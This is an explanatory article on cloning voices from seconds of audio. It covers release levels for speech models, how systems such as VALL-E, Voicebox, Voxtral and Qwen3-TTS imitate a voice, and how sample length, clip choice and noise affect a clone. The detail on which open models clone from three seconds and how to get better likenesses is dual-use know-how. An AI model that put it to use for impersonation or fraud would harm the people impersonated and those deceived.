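# Voice cloning from short audio samples, and what withholding a model prevents

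## What voice cloning is and the ways access to it can be limited

Voice cloning uses software to generate speech that sounds like a particular real person saying words they never said. The software works from a recording of that person saying something else. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) described Voice Engine, which worked from a single 15-second recording. The company previewed the system but chose not to release it widely, citing the potential for misuse. Less than two years later, the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, described a system that clones a voice from three seconds of audio. The team made the whole system free to download.

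People have good reasons to clone voices. Someone about to lose their speech to illness can keep a synthetic version of their voice. Doctors used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project. Film-makers and companies dub videos into other languages in the original speaker's voice, and publishers use synthetic voices for narration.

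Voice cloning also enables fraud and impersonation, and it threatens the income of people who sell their voices. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) classifies 82 separate risks, drawn from 569 recorded incidents, 1,067 reports from people in the United States and 2,221 Reddit discussions. The risks include attacks on voice-based security checks, false statements in a public figure's voice, and the reuse of actors' recordings without permission.

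### From typed text to a particular voice

Text-to-speech software turns written text into spoken audio. For most of its history, users had few voices to choose from. King (2026) explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that engineers fix a classical system's small set of voices when they build it, and that the voices in commercial products belong to professional actors recorded in a studio. The method behind the first Siri and Alexa voices stitched speech together from a database, typically a few tens of hours of one person talking, so a recording as short as a voicemail greeting was not enough to build a stranger's voice.

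Cloning needs only a reference sample, the recording of the target speaker from which the clone is made. A system can use this sample in two different ways.

The older way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on recordings of one speaker. This changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it produces. ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, offers a "professional" clone of this kind and recommends between 30 minutes and three hours of audio for it. Its "instant" clone needs about a minute, because it works the other way, by zero-shot cloning: the sample goes into the model alongside the text each time, and the weights stay as they were. According to ElevenLabs, fine-tuning captures a speaker's stylistic habits and emotional range more reliably. Voice Engine was a zero-shot system. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and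 our safety research* (2024) stresses that the company did no fine-tuning for any specific speaker. (King points out that "zero-shot" is a slightly odd name, since developers train these models precisely to imitate a sample. Only the speaker is new.)

To clone a voice by fine-tuning, a person needs either the model's weights or a provider willing to do the training. Zero-shot cloning requires only a model that accepts a voice sample as input, and a developer can disable that input while leaving the rest of the model working.

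In many systems, an encoder turns the reference sample into the codes or numbers the speech model needs. The encoder in *Voxtral TTS*, a model from the French company Mistral AI, accepts between 3 and 30 seconds of speech and converts each second into 12.5 frames of 37 codes (*Voxtral TTS*, 2026). A ten-second clip becomes 125 frames, or 4,625 codes. The speech model receives those codes followed by the text and generates new codes in the same voice, which a decoder turns into sound. The speech model cannot take in a sound file directly, so it cannot use the clip without the encoder.

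Control over access also depends on whose computer runs the model. In a hosted service, the model runs on the provider's machines. The customer sends a sentence over the internet and gets audio back, and the provider can check, log or refuse each request. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model on their own computer, where the provider can't see how they use it.

### Speaking in someone else's voice

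Voice conversion is closely related to cloning from text, in which a user types a sentence and hears it in the target's voice. With conversion, the user speaks the sentence instead, and it comes out sounding like the target. *FabasedVC* (2025), which proposes a new conversion method, notes that in existing systems the length and rhythm of the output closely follow the source recording. The user therefore supplies much of the delivery, including the pauses and stressed words, whereas a text-based system has to generate a plausible delivery itself.

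Conversion can run in real time, which suits live conversation, but somebody has to talk for every second of output. Text-based systems work from text, which another program can supply in any quantity. The difference in speed has narrowed, since fast text-based systems can now answer within a fraction of a second. King describes the underlying methods as steadily converging, with some systems doing both jobs. A third technique, speech editing, changes some of the words in a genuine recording and leaves the rest alone.

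Researchers disagree about what counts as voice cloning. Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), in *Voice Cloning*, a survey meant to standardise the vocabulary, include only text-to-speech systems, not voice conversion. They also report that some researchers use the term however much audio a system uses, while others reserve it for systems that use small samples. One earlier group they cite used it for any technology that imitates a speaker. This broad sense is hard to avoid when discussing impersonation, because a person who answers the phone can't hear which method produced the voice. A developer who withholds a text-to-speech system doesn't limit access to conversion tools.

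### Five levels of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divided access to generative AI systems of all kinds into six levels, from fully closed through staged, hosted, programmable and downloadable to fully open. Speech models need a slightly different scale because a developer can release the ability to generate speech while withholding the ability to clone a new voice. The five levels below cover the main cases, from most to least restrictive.

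1. Published samples only. Outsiders can listen to clips and perhaps read a paper. They cannot type a sentence of their own or submit a recording, and they judge the system by examples its developer picked, which Solaiman warns may be cherry-picked. Voice Engine's custom voices stood here for the general public in 2024, although a small group of partners had access under terms that required the original speaker's explicit consent. Meta, the owner of Facebook, took the same course with a speech model called Voicebox and cited the risk of misuse. A detailed paper still gives something away, since other researchers can use it to build their own version.

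2. Preset voices only. Outsiders can have any text the provider allows read aloud, but only in voices from a fixed list. OpenAI offers 13 built-in voices in its text-to-speech service. The service started in November 2023 with six, and the model behind them was Voice Engine: actors recorded a 15-second sample for each voice, as OpenAI later explained. So developers were already paying to use the model months before the company announced that it would hold back custom voices. What the public lacked was the ability to choose the sample. A preset voice can still read out a lie, but it cannot pass for the listener's daughter unless she happens to sound like the actor.

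3. Hosted cloning with checks. Outsiders can submit a new voice, provided they satisfy the provider that the speaker agrees. OpenAI now sells this too, to eligible customers who apply through its sales team. The speaker must read out a set sentence of consent, a second recording of up to 60 seconds supplies the voice, and the two must match. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. Customers never hold the model, so they cannot switch the checks off. The provider can also limit how much they generate, watch for suspicious patterns and close their accounts. All of this rests on the checks working, and on the provider caring to enforce them.

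4. Downloadable weights without the encoder. Outsiders can run the speech model on their own hardware, with no account and no log, and produce as much audio as they like. They cannot give it a new voice in the ordinary way, because the part that reads a reference sample is missing. Kyutai, a French research laboratory, released a model in this form in July 2025. It kept back what it calls the voice embedding model so that people's voices "are only cloned consensually", and offered a library of ready-made voices, to which the public could donate their own. Mistral did much the same in March 2026. Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the model's download page, lists 20 preset voices and directs anyone who wants a different one to the company's hosted studio. The model fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide from the makers of a popular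 program for running such models, warns that a request with a reference recording fails with an error about the encoder weights. This leads to an odd mismatch. In Mistral's own listening test, people preferred Voxtral's clones to those of an ElevenLabs model 68.4% of the time, and cloning is the function that the download lacks.

5. Complete open release. Outsiders get everything, including the cloning function, and can do whatever the model can do. Qwen3-TTS is an example: the team published both the speech models and the encoder-decoder pairs, under a licence that permits commercial use and modification. The developer can ask users to behave, and a licence may give it grounds to sue, but it has no request to refuse and no account to close. Nor can it change its mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that nobody can recall weights after their release, and that users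 can remove the safeguards of such models more easily. That applies to level 4 as well, for the parts the developer did publish.

Each level describes a function of a model at a particular time, so a company can be at several levels at once. OpenAI kept custom voices at the first level while it sold preset ones at the second, then moved custom voices to the third. Mistral offers the same model at levels three and four. Kyutai withheld a component in July 2025 out of concern for consent. It later published Pocket TTS, a much smaller model that runs in real time on an ordinary processor. According to Kyutai's site, users who run the model themselves can clone the voice in any audio sample.

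### What a restriction has to beat

A restriction prevents only the misuse that people cannot carry out about as easily and as well some other way, so publishing only samples is not necessarily the safest of the five levels. King reports that Meta decided to keep the Voicebox model and its code private, but adds that a bad actor could build a system from plenty of other open-source code.

The effect of restricting access to a voice-cloning model depends on what else is available. Suppose someone wants to fake a phone call from a colleague but can't get access to Voice Engine. If a free download does the job about as well after an evening's work, the restriction delays them by an evening. If the free alternatives sound worse, or require skill and equipment the person lacks, the restriction may prevent the call. A hosted substitute that keeps records might also deter them, even if it produces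 a perfect clone. The alternatives change as other developers publish their work, so withholding a model in early 2024 may have prevented more than it would today. A later section roughly calculates the effect of a restriction.

Even when substitutes exist, withholding a model can serve purposes other than denying people a tool. Meta had built a detector for Voicebox's output, and King notes that publishing the code would have allowed people to alter the model substantially, potentially enough to evade the detector. OpenAI presented its preview partly as a warning, and used it to urge banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Such a warning can be worth giving even if the company expects someone else to release an equivalent model, provided the banks act before that happens.

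## How a model imitates a voice from a few seconds of audio

A zero-shot cloning system takes a reference sample and a text and produces a sound file. Raw sound is awkward to generate directly because a typical recording has 24,000 measurements a second, each with 65,536 possible values. Most systems therefore generate a compact description of the new speech, which a final component turns into sound. Systems differ in what the description contains and how they use the reference sample.

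### The separate speaker encoder

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an early Google system that could work from a few seconds of speech. The system chains together three independently trained networks.

The speaker encoder takes the reference sample and reduces it to 256 numbers, the speaker embedding. Jia and colleagues trained this network on a task that involves no speech generation at all: telling whether two recordings come from the same person. Training pulled embeddings of the same speaker together and pushed those of different speakers apart, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

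$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when their directions are unrelated. Later papers use the same formula, with other embedding networks, to report speaker similarity. The original network's training data was 36 million short voice-search recordings from 18,000 people. It needed no transcripts, so it was far cheaper than the data for a speech generator.

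The synthesizer receives the text as a string of phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and combines it with the embedding at every time step. It produces a mel spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the speech has in each of 80 frequency bands over time. A vocoder converts this grid into sound. The vocoder doesn't need the embedding because the spectrogram already contains everything that distinguishes the voice.

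The clones were recognisable but rough. Listeners rated how alike two speakers sounded from 1 to 5. Pairs of genuine recordings of one person scored 4.67, and pairs from two different people of the same gender scored 2.25. Clones of people absent from the training data scored 3.28, a little under halfway between. The system reproduced gender and pitch but lost some of the speaker's characteristic delivery, and sometimes the accent.

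Similarity rose from 2.85 with one second of reference speech to 3.31 with three seconds, but longer recordings did not raise it further. Jia and colleagues attributed this limit to the embedding, which gives the synthesizer only 256 numbers however long the recording is.

### Turning speech into codes

Later systems avoided this bottleneck by giving the speech model the sample itself, compressed by an audio codec. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022) introduced one widely used codec, EnCodec. Its encoder turns audio recorded at 24,000 measurements a second into 75 frames a second, each a list of numbers, and EnCodec then replaces each frame with a few codes.

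The codec replaces each frame with a series of codes that approximate it more and more closely. It has several codebooks, each a table of 1,024 standard entries. It finds the entry in the first codebook closest to the frame and records that entry's position as the first code. Then it subtracts the entry from the frame and looks up the remainder in the second codebook, and so on. The first code contributes most, and each later one corrects a smaller error, much like giving a length as 3 metres, plus 40 centimetres, plus 2 millimetres. To get the sound back, the codec adds up the entries for each frame and passes the sums through its decoder.

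With eight codebooks, a three-second sample comes to

$$3 \times 75 \times 8 = 1{,}800 \text{ codes.}$$

Each code identifies one of 1,024 entries, which takes 10 bits. The whole sample therefore fits into 18,000 bits, or 2,250 bytes, which is less than a page of typed text.

### Continuing the recording: VALL-E

Once speech is a string of codes, a language model can handle it much as it handles words. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, did this with VALL-E, a system Microsoft did not release to the public. VALL-E predicts the next audio code from the text and the codes before it, just as a text model predicts the next word from the words before it. If the earlier codes come from a recording of a woman, the most likely continuation is more speech in her voice.

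Write $x$ for the phonemes, $\tilde C$ for the codes of the sample, and $C$ for the codes of the new speech. $C$ is a grid with one row for each of $T$ frames and one column for each of the eight codebooks, so $c_{t,j}$ is the code at frame $t$ from codebook $j$. VALL-E splits the probability of the whole grid like this:

$$p(C\mid x,\tilde C)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p\big(c_{t,1}\mid c_{<t,1},\tilde C_{:,1},x\big)\;\times\;\prod_{j=2}^{8}p\big(c_{:,j}\mid C_{:,<j},x,\tilde C\big)$$

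The first product covers the first codebook. One network generates these codes one at a time, each depending on all the codes before it, which also determines how fast the speaker talks and how long the sentence lasts. The second product covers the other seven codebooks. Another network generates these one codebook after another, producing the codes for every frame in parallel. Ten seconds of speech contain 6,000 codes. Generating them all one by one would take 6,000 steps, while this scheme takes 750 steps for the first codebook and seven passes for the rest.

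To clone a voice, the user supplies the sample, its transcript, and the new text. The system joins the transcript and the new text into one script and puts the sample's codes at the start of the audio, as if the model had already read the first part aloud. The model then generates codes for the rest of the script, and the codec's decoder turns them into sound.

Wang and colleagues trained the first network on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 speakers, with transcripts from speech-recognition software. They trained it to predict the next code in excerpts of 10 to 20 seconds. The opening of each excerpt serves as a voice sample for the rest, so they didn't need to train the network separately on cloning.

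When the sample was withheld from VALL-E's first network, speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the rate of wrongly recognised words stayed at 5.9%. For comparison, genuine pairs of recordings from one speaker scored 0.754 for similarity. The sample therefore supplied the voice, while the text determined what was said. VALL-E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words, a weakness that comes with generating codes in sequence. Because it picks codes partly at random, the same inputs give a different reading each time.

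### Filling a gap: Voicebox

Meta's Voicebox achieves a similar result with a different training task, which Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) call speech infilling. They blanked out most or all of the audio in transcribed recordings and trained a network to restore the missing part from the full transcript and any remaining audio.

To clone a voice, the system puts the sample first, leaves a gap after it, and supplies the text for both. The speech that fills the gap has to fit the audio next to it, so it comes out in the same voice. The gap can also be in the middle of a genuine recording, which lets the same model edit speech. VALL-E can't do this smoothly because it only takes account of the audio before the gap.

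Voicebox works on mel spectrograms and fills the entire gap at once. A small network first predicts how long each phoneme should last. The main network then uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it in steps towards speech. At each step the network outputs a velocity, which is how fast and in which direction each number in the spectrogram should change.

For training, take a real spectrogram $x$, a grid of random noise $x_0$ of the same size, and a time $t$ between 0 and 1. The point on the path between them is

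$$x_t=\big(1-(1-\sigma_{\min})t\big)x_0+t\,x$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is tiny, typically 0.00001. For practical purposes $x_t$ is a straight blend, all noise at $t=0$ and all speech at $t=1$. The correct velocity along this line is $u_t=x-(1-\sigma_{\min})x_0$, or very nearly $x-x_0$. The network $v_t$ receives the blend, the audio outside the gap ($x_{\text{ctx}}$) and the phoneme for each frame ($z$), and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimise

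$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,m\odot\big(u_t-v_t(x_t,x_{\text{ctx}},z;\theta)\big)\big\|^2$$

This is the squared error of the predicted velocity, averaged over many recordings, gaps, noise grids and times. The mask $m$ is 1 inside the gap and 0 outside, so only errors inside the gap count.

For example, suppose one cell of the grid has a noise value of 0.2 and a true value of 1.0. A quarter of the way from the noise to the true value, the blend is 0.4. The network receives 0.4, together with the surrounding audio and the text, and should output 0.8, the true value minus the noise.

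When it generates new speech there is no true value to aim at, and many readings of a sentence would fit. The velocity that minimises the error is an average over all of them, so one big leap would land on a blur. Short steps let the result settle gradually on one reading:

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\Delta t\cdot v_t$$

Le and colleagues found that their model, Voicebox, could produce very good speech with fewer than ten evaluations of the network, though they used 32 by default. With three-second samples, Voicebox had a word error rate of 1.9%, compared with 5.9% for VALL-E, and a speaker similarity of 0.681, compared with 0.580. It also ran up to 20 times faster. The researchers could not compare the two models in listening tests because they had no access to VALL-E.

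### Combining the two methods

Generating in sequence keeps a long sentence coherent, and flow matching is good at fine acoustic detail. Mistral's system uses each for the part it suits. Of the 37 codes in each Voxtral frame, as *Voxtral TTS* explains, one is "semantic", chosen from 8,192 entries, and Mistral trained it to match the internal states of a speech-recognition model, so that it follows the words. The other 36 are "acoustic", with 21 possible levels each, and cover the remaining detail of the sound. At 12.5 frames a second, the total is

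$$12.5\times(\log_2 8192+36\times\log_2 21)\approx 2{,}140 \text{ bits per second,}$$

about a third of what VALL-E's codes take up.

A model produces a sentence in a cloned voice as follows. The parameter counts (the number of weights in each part) are from Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026).

1. The encoder half of the codec (300 million parameters in all) converts the sample into frames of codes. This is the part missing from the public download.
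2. The backbone, a network of 3.4 billion parameters that Mistral adapted from one of its text models, takes in the sample's frames and then the text.
3. For each new frame, the backbone predicts the semantic code and passes its internal state $h$ to a flow-matching network of 390 million parameters. That network starts with 36 random numbers, moves them in eight steps to 36 acoustic values, and rounds each to the nearest of the 21 levels.
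4. The finished frame goes back into the backbone, which starts on the next one. This repeats until the backbone produces a code that marks the end, and the decoder half of the codec turns the frames into sound.

Mistral's model takes 125 backbone steps to generate ten seconds of speech, compared with 750 for VALL-E. Mistral also tried generating the acoustic codes one after another, but this took 36 steps per frame, compared with eight for flow matching, and human evaluators found the speech less expressive.

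At each of the eight steps, the flow-matching network runs twice, once with the backbone's state and once with a blank in its place, and the system combines the two velocities:

$$v=\alpha\,v_\theta(x_t,t,h)+(1-\alpha)\,v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

With $\alpha$ above 1, this exaggerates whatever difference the state makes, and Mistral settled on 1.2. The double run may explain why the company's announcement speaks of 16 evaluations per frame and the paper of eight. (They also disagree about the length of the sample: 5 to 25 seconds in one, 3 to 30 in the other.)

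Unlike VALL-E and Voicebox, Voxtral doesn't need a transcript of the voice sample. It was trained to generate a recording from that recording's text and a separate, untranscribed voice sample.

Qwen3-TTS supports both arrangements. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, it can take an embedding from a speaker encoder, which is fast, or a sample with its transcript, which preserves the speaker's delivery better. The 2018 system also used a speaker encoder, but the Qwen team trained theirs together with the speech model. In the version with 12.5 frames a second, each frame has 16 codes. The backbone predicts the first code, a smaller module predicts the other 15, and a light decoder turns them all into sound without flow matching. The first audio is ready after about a tenth of a second. Another version uses 25 frames a second with one code each, and needs flow matching to turn the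 codes back into detailed sound.

*MiniMax-Speech* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, compares these two ways of supplying a voice. In an English test, adding a transcribed sample to the embedding raised speaker similarity from 0.692 to 0.738. But it also raised the word error rate from 1.65% to 1.90%, and listeners found the speech less natural. The transcribed sample tied the model to the way the person happened to speak in that clip.

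| System | What a three-second sample becomes | Transcript of the sample | How new speech is generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 256 numbers | Not needed | Spectrogram in sequence, then a vocoder |
| VALL-E | 1,800 codes | Needed | First codebook in sequence, then seven parallel passes |
| Voicebox | 24,000 spectrogram values | Needed | Whole gap at once by flow matching |
| Voxtral TTS | About 1,390 codes | Not needed | Frame by frame, with flow matching inside each frame |
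| Qwen3-TTS (12.5 frames a second) | An embedding, or 600 codes | Only with the codes | Frame by frame, 16 predicted codes each |

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) presents a newer Qwen model. In July 2026, the model narrowly led a public ranking based on blind listening comparisons. That ranking compares providers' ready-made voices, so it doesn't measure how well the model clones a voice.

### Why a few seconds are enough

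Three seconds of speech contain seven or eight words, which leave out many of the sounds of English. The clone can still pronounce every sound because the model was already trained on speech from thousands of people or more. Voices vary in regular ways. The same throat and mouth shape all of a person's vowels, so their "ah" is good evidence about their "ee". The sample only has to show where the speaker's voice falls within the range covered in training.

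Rough arithmetic makes it less surprising that a few seconds of audio are enough. In principle, singling out one person among eight billion takes 33 bits of information. A three-second sample in VALL-E's codes has 18,000 bits. Most of them describe the words and the background, but that leaves plenty for the voice. Timbre, the basic colour of a voice, also stays fairly constant in one speaker, so almost any few seconds will reveal it.

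If this explanation is right, cloning should improve as the training data covers more speakers, and Jia and colleagues found that it did. Listeners rated the clones 2.23 out of 5 for similarity when the speaker encoder was trained on 1,200 people, and 3.03 when it was trained on 18,000. But the number of speakers wasn't the only difference, because the recordings came from different sources and the smallest encoders also produced smaller embeddings. Going from 2,400 speakers to 8,400 added only 0.11, so the number of speakers can't explain the whole improvement.

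The synthesizer also needs to be trained on a variety of speakers. When Jia and colleagues trained it on about 100 speakers and tested it on people from another collection of recordings, its speech sounded natural but scored 1.82 for similarity to the target speaker, about the same as the 1.83 scored by two different people of the same gender in that collection.

Another of their experiments shows that the model has learned a range of voices, not just the individual voices in its training data. They skipped the encoder and gave the synthesizer random points in the embedding space. It produced natural-sounding speech in voices that belonged to no real person. The average cosine similarity between these voices and their nearest neighbours in the synthesizer's training data was only 0.222.

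Training sets have since grown much larger. Qwen3-TTS was trained on more than five million hours of speech. The ability to imitate a voice seems to come mainly from this broad first phase of training. After that phase, Mistral tuned Voxtral on pairs of better and worse outputs, chosen partly for speaker similarity. *Voxtral TTS* reports that the tuning reduced skipped words but changed similarity by no more than 0.01.

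Cloning works less well for voices that are scarce in the training data. Wang and colleagues got weaker results on a collection with many accents than on audiobooks like those in the training set, and concluded that even 60,000 hours did not cover everyone's voice. The 2018 speaker encoder was trained only on North American speech, and its clones of a mostly British group of speakers sometimes had the wrong accent. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that cloning from embeddings also gets worse when the sample is noisy or very short.

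### What a short sample leaves out

People recognise one another by more than timbre. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues distinguish anatomical features, such as timbre and pitch range, from behavioural ones, such as rhythm, pronunciation habits and the way a speaker runs words together (*Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, 2025). A short clip gives good evidence of the anatomical features, but it captures only some of the speaker's behaviour, on one occasion. For example, nobody can tell from three seconds of audio whether a speaker who pauses before a verb does so habitually.

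Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, tested how much more audio a model needs to pick up a speaker's rate, emphasis and intonation. They gave Qwen3-TTS a component that can take in very long samples, and compared its output with genuine recordings of 37 Chinese and English speakers reading the same sentences. As the sample grew from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, the match in these habits generally improved until about ten minutes and then levelled off. The match in timbre, the basic sound of the voice, hardly changed over the whole range, so 30 seconds had already given the model about as much information about timbre as it could use.

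Listeners also rated the modified model's delivery as closer to the genuine recording. On a scale from 1 to 5, the ordinary model with a ten-second sample scored 2.94 in Chinese and 3.13 in English, and the modified model with ten minutes of audio scored 3.53 in both. Some of that gain comes from the extra training the modified model received, and only three listeners rated each item.

When the sample doesn't show how a person would say something, the model uses a delivery that is plausible for the text or copies the one in the clip. VALL-E, for example, reproduced anger from an angry sample and echo from one recorded in an echoing room. But a sample with flat intonation can produce flat speech even where the text calls for emotion, as *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) points out. Mistral had the same problem when it raised the guidance factor $\alpha$.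 Most automatic scores improved, including speaker similarity, but human evaluators noticed that the speech stuck too closely to the sample and missed emotions implied by the text. To get a particular emotion from Voxtral, Mistral's testers gave it another recording in which the same speaker already expressed that emotion, which isn't possible for someone who has only a single calm clip of the speaker.

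Mistral advertises that Voxtral captures a speaker's personality, including natural pauses, rhythm and disfluencies. Its more exact description is that these are similar to the ones in the reference clip. That is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that the model can copy a stumble in the clip but has no information about how the person usually stumbles.

The usual similarity scores don't capture much of this. Carbonneau and colleagues took seven widely used embedding networks and tried to predict measurable features of a recording from its embedding. They recovered average pitch and voice quality easily but had difficulty with speaking rate, the length of sounds, and variation in pitch and loudness. A clone can therefore score well even if it pauses in the wrong places. It can even outscore the real person. In the English test that *MiniMax-Speech* used, a second genuine recording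 of each speaker scored 0.730 against the sample, and the clone made with a transcribed sample scored 0.738. This is probably because the clone imitates one particular clip, whereas people vary between recordings.

In these systems, the user supplies the text, and the voice sample has no influence on it. The clone therefore lacks the speaker's verbal habits, such as what they call their sister, how they open a phone call, which phrases they overuse and what they would never say, unless whoever writes the text already knows them.

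## How much audio, equipment and money a clone takes

Several current systems can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and a free model that does so runs on a gaming computer. These are the minimum requirements. A clone that sounds close to the speaker and gets nearly every word right usually needs more audio, though often only a few seconds more.

### The sample lengths developers state

Some developers state the shortest clip their software accepts, and others state the length they recommend. In *Alania-2* (2026), Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues give both for a Turkish system that their company, PatientDesk AI, offers as a hosted service. It accepts samples of 3 to 30 seconds, but they recommend 20 to 30. The VoxCPM Team says in *VoxCPM2* (2026), the guide to a free model that covers 30 languages, that fine-tuning needs 5 to 10 minutes of audio.

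| System | Method | Shortest sample stated | Recommended or usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | Zero-shot | 3 seconds | – |
| Voxtral TTS | Zero-shot | 3 seconds | Up to 30 seconds |
| Alania-2, instant clone | Zero-shot | 3 seconds | 20–30 seconds |
| Voice Engine | Zero-shot | – | 15 seconds |
| ElevenLabs, instant clone | Zero-shot | – | About 1 minute |
| Alania-2, professional clone | Fine-tuning | 1 minute | 1–5 minutes |
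| VoxCPM2, fine-tuned | Fine-tuning | 5 minutes | 5–10 minutes |
| ElevenLabs, professional clone | Fine-tuning | – | 30 minutes to 3 hours |

The stated minimum amount of audio has hardly changed in years. VALL-E worked from three seconds in 2023, and Schneier's security blog post *Voice Cloning with Very Short Samples* (2024) pointed to research that used samples of 1 to 12 seconds. The minimum is a poor measure of progress because newer systems mostly get better results from the same three seconds, as Voicebox did compared with VALL-E.

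### What a longer sample adds

In *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, Turetzky and Adi (2026) measured the effect of clip length on three open models. They took clips of 3, 5 and 10 seconds from 400 YouTube recordings and compared each clone with other passages by the same speaker.

| Model | Speaker similarity at 3, 5 and 10 seconds | Wrong words at 3, 5 and 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
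| Qwen3-TTS | 0.556, 0.604, 0.650 | 4.3%, 4.2%, 4.0% |
| Chatterbox | 0.522, 0.573, 0.622 | 2.8%, 2.8%, 2.7% |
| F5-TTS | 0.538, 0.603, 0.663 | 6.2%, 5.5%, 4.7% |

Lengthening the clip from three seconds to ten raised similarity by about 0.1 in every model, but only F5-TTS made many fewer word errors. Longer clips also prevented some failures in which at least half the words came out wrong or the speech ran on without stopping. For Qwen3-TTS, these failures fell from 3.1% of outputs to 1.6%.

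Studies disagree about when a longer sample stops improving the clone. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), similarity levelled off at four seconds and dropped sharply below two. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), ratings of similarity on a five-point scale rose from 3.87 with two seconds to 4.02 with six, then levelled off. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models and found steep gains up to about 8 to 12 seconds, after which the stronger models kept improving. In *RSE-TTS* (2026), a test with 30 speakers, similarity was still rising at the longest length tried, from 0.378 at 3 seconds to 0.448 at 6, 0.518 at 12 and 0.569 at 24.

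The disagreement probably arises because some models can use more of a sample than others. The 2018 system, for example, reduced every recording to 256 numbers. Scores aren't comparable between studies, because they depend on the network that computes the embeddings. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* reports F5-TTS scores of 0.647 from one network and 0.742 from another on the same English test.

A sample can also be too long. The similarity of Alania-2's output to the original voice rose from 0.56 with a five-second sample to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With 60 seconds the model failed, with a character error rate of 47%, and with 120 seconds the rate was 90%. The limit depends on the model. The version of Qwen3-TTS that Chen and colleagues modified could handle half an hour of audio.

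Fine-tuning uses longer recordings, and it gave Alania-2 a clearly closer match. Across four speakers, similarity rose from 0.651 with instant cloning to 0.770 with fine-tuning. But more audio did not always help. For one speaker, a clone trained on 580 seconds scored 0.68, while one trained on 78 seconds scored 0.72. Saygili and colleagues attribute this to how well the recording sessions matched.

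Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the ordinary Qwen3-TTS separately for each of their 37 speakers, using about 1.7 hours of audio per person. Listeners rated the delivery 3.47 out of 5 in Chinese and 3.27 in English. These scores were above those of the ordinary model with a ten-second sample and slightly below those of the modified model with ten minutes. Errors rose from 0.7% to 1.8% of characters in Chinese and from 1.3% to 1.9% of words in English.

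### Which few seconds, and how clean

Clips of equal length from the same recording can give quite different results. In the main part of an October 2026 study, Turetzky and Adi took more than 1,500 YouTube recordings and cut a random 30-second stretch of each into 19 overlapping clips: ten of 3 seconds, six of 5 and three of 10. Four models used every clip to read five sentences in the speaker's voice, three times each. Speech-recognition software then counted the words that came out wrong.

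The researchers used these results to train a small network to rank a speaker's clips by sound alone, and tested it on 400 new recordings. Using the network's choice instead of a random clip reduced Qwen3-TTS's word error rate by 1.36 percentage points, or 32%, and F5-TTS's by 43%. It hardly affected how much the clone sounded like the speaker, with Qwen3-TTS's similarity score falling by 0.002.

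The network was choosing clips for clarity, so this doesn't show that every clip gives an equally good likeness. Turetzky and Adi also tried generating a dozen sentences from each three-second clip and keeping the clip that scored highest for similarity. This raised Qwen3-TTS's similarity by 0.077, compared with 0.094 from using ten seconds of audio instead of three. The clips that gave the closest likeness were largely the same across the four models, but the clips that gave the clearest speech varied much more.

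The gain in clarity is also hard to hear in any one sentence, because the network mainly avoids occasional errors. Seven listeners compared clones made from clips the network picked with clones made from clips a standard audio-quality predictor picked, and they judged most pairs about equally clear.

*When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) likewise reports that quality matters more than duration. In its experiments, sample length had no consistent effect, and some speakers' clones got worse as the sample grew. But the researchers made long samples by joining short ones and short samples by cutting up long ones, so unnatural breaks may have hidden a real effect.

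Background noise can harm a clone more than a short sample does. Noise only 12 decibels below the speech made Alania-2 skip between 29% and 49% of the words. But when Jin and colleagues added everyday sounds such as traffic and cafeteria noise, word errors barely rose in about half of their 18 models. A second person talking over the sample reduced the clone's similarity to the original speaker in all 18.

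Developers now train for bad recordings. For Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, the Qwen team degraded the samples with noise, echo, and the sound of phones and laptop microphones, and trained the model to produce clean speech from them. They then tested it on 894 noisy, echoing or telephone-like recordings in Chinese and English. It got between 0.7% and 1.6% of the words wrong, with similarity between 0.74 and 0.77. The older Qwen3-TTS got 2.0% to 2.9% wrong, with similarity between 0.63 and 0.71. (No clean recordings of these speakers existed for comparison, so the similarity scores are only a rough guide.)

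*Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026) found that cleaning up the sample before cloning improved sound quality and reduced word errors but made the clones less like the speaker. The Qwen team saw the same trade-off in MiniMax's hosted service, where the noise-removal setting lowered similarity from 0.67 to 0.64 on noisy samples. Noise removal presumably takes away some of the voice too.

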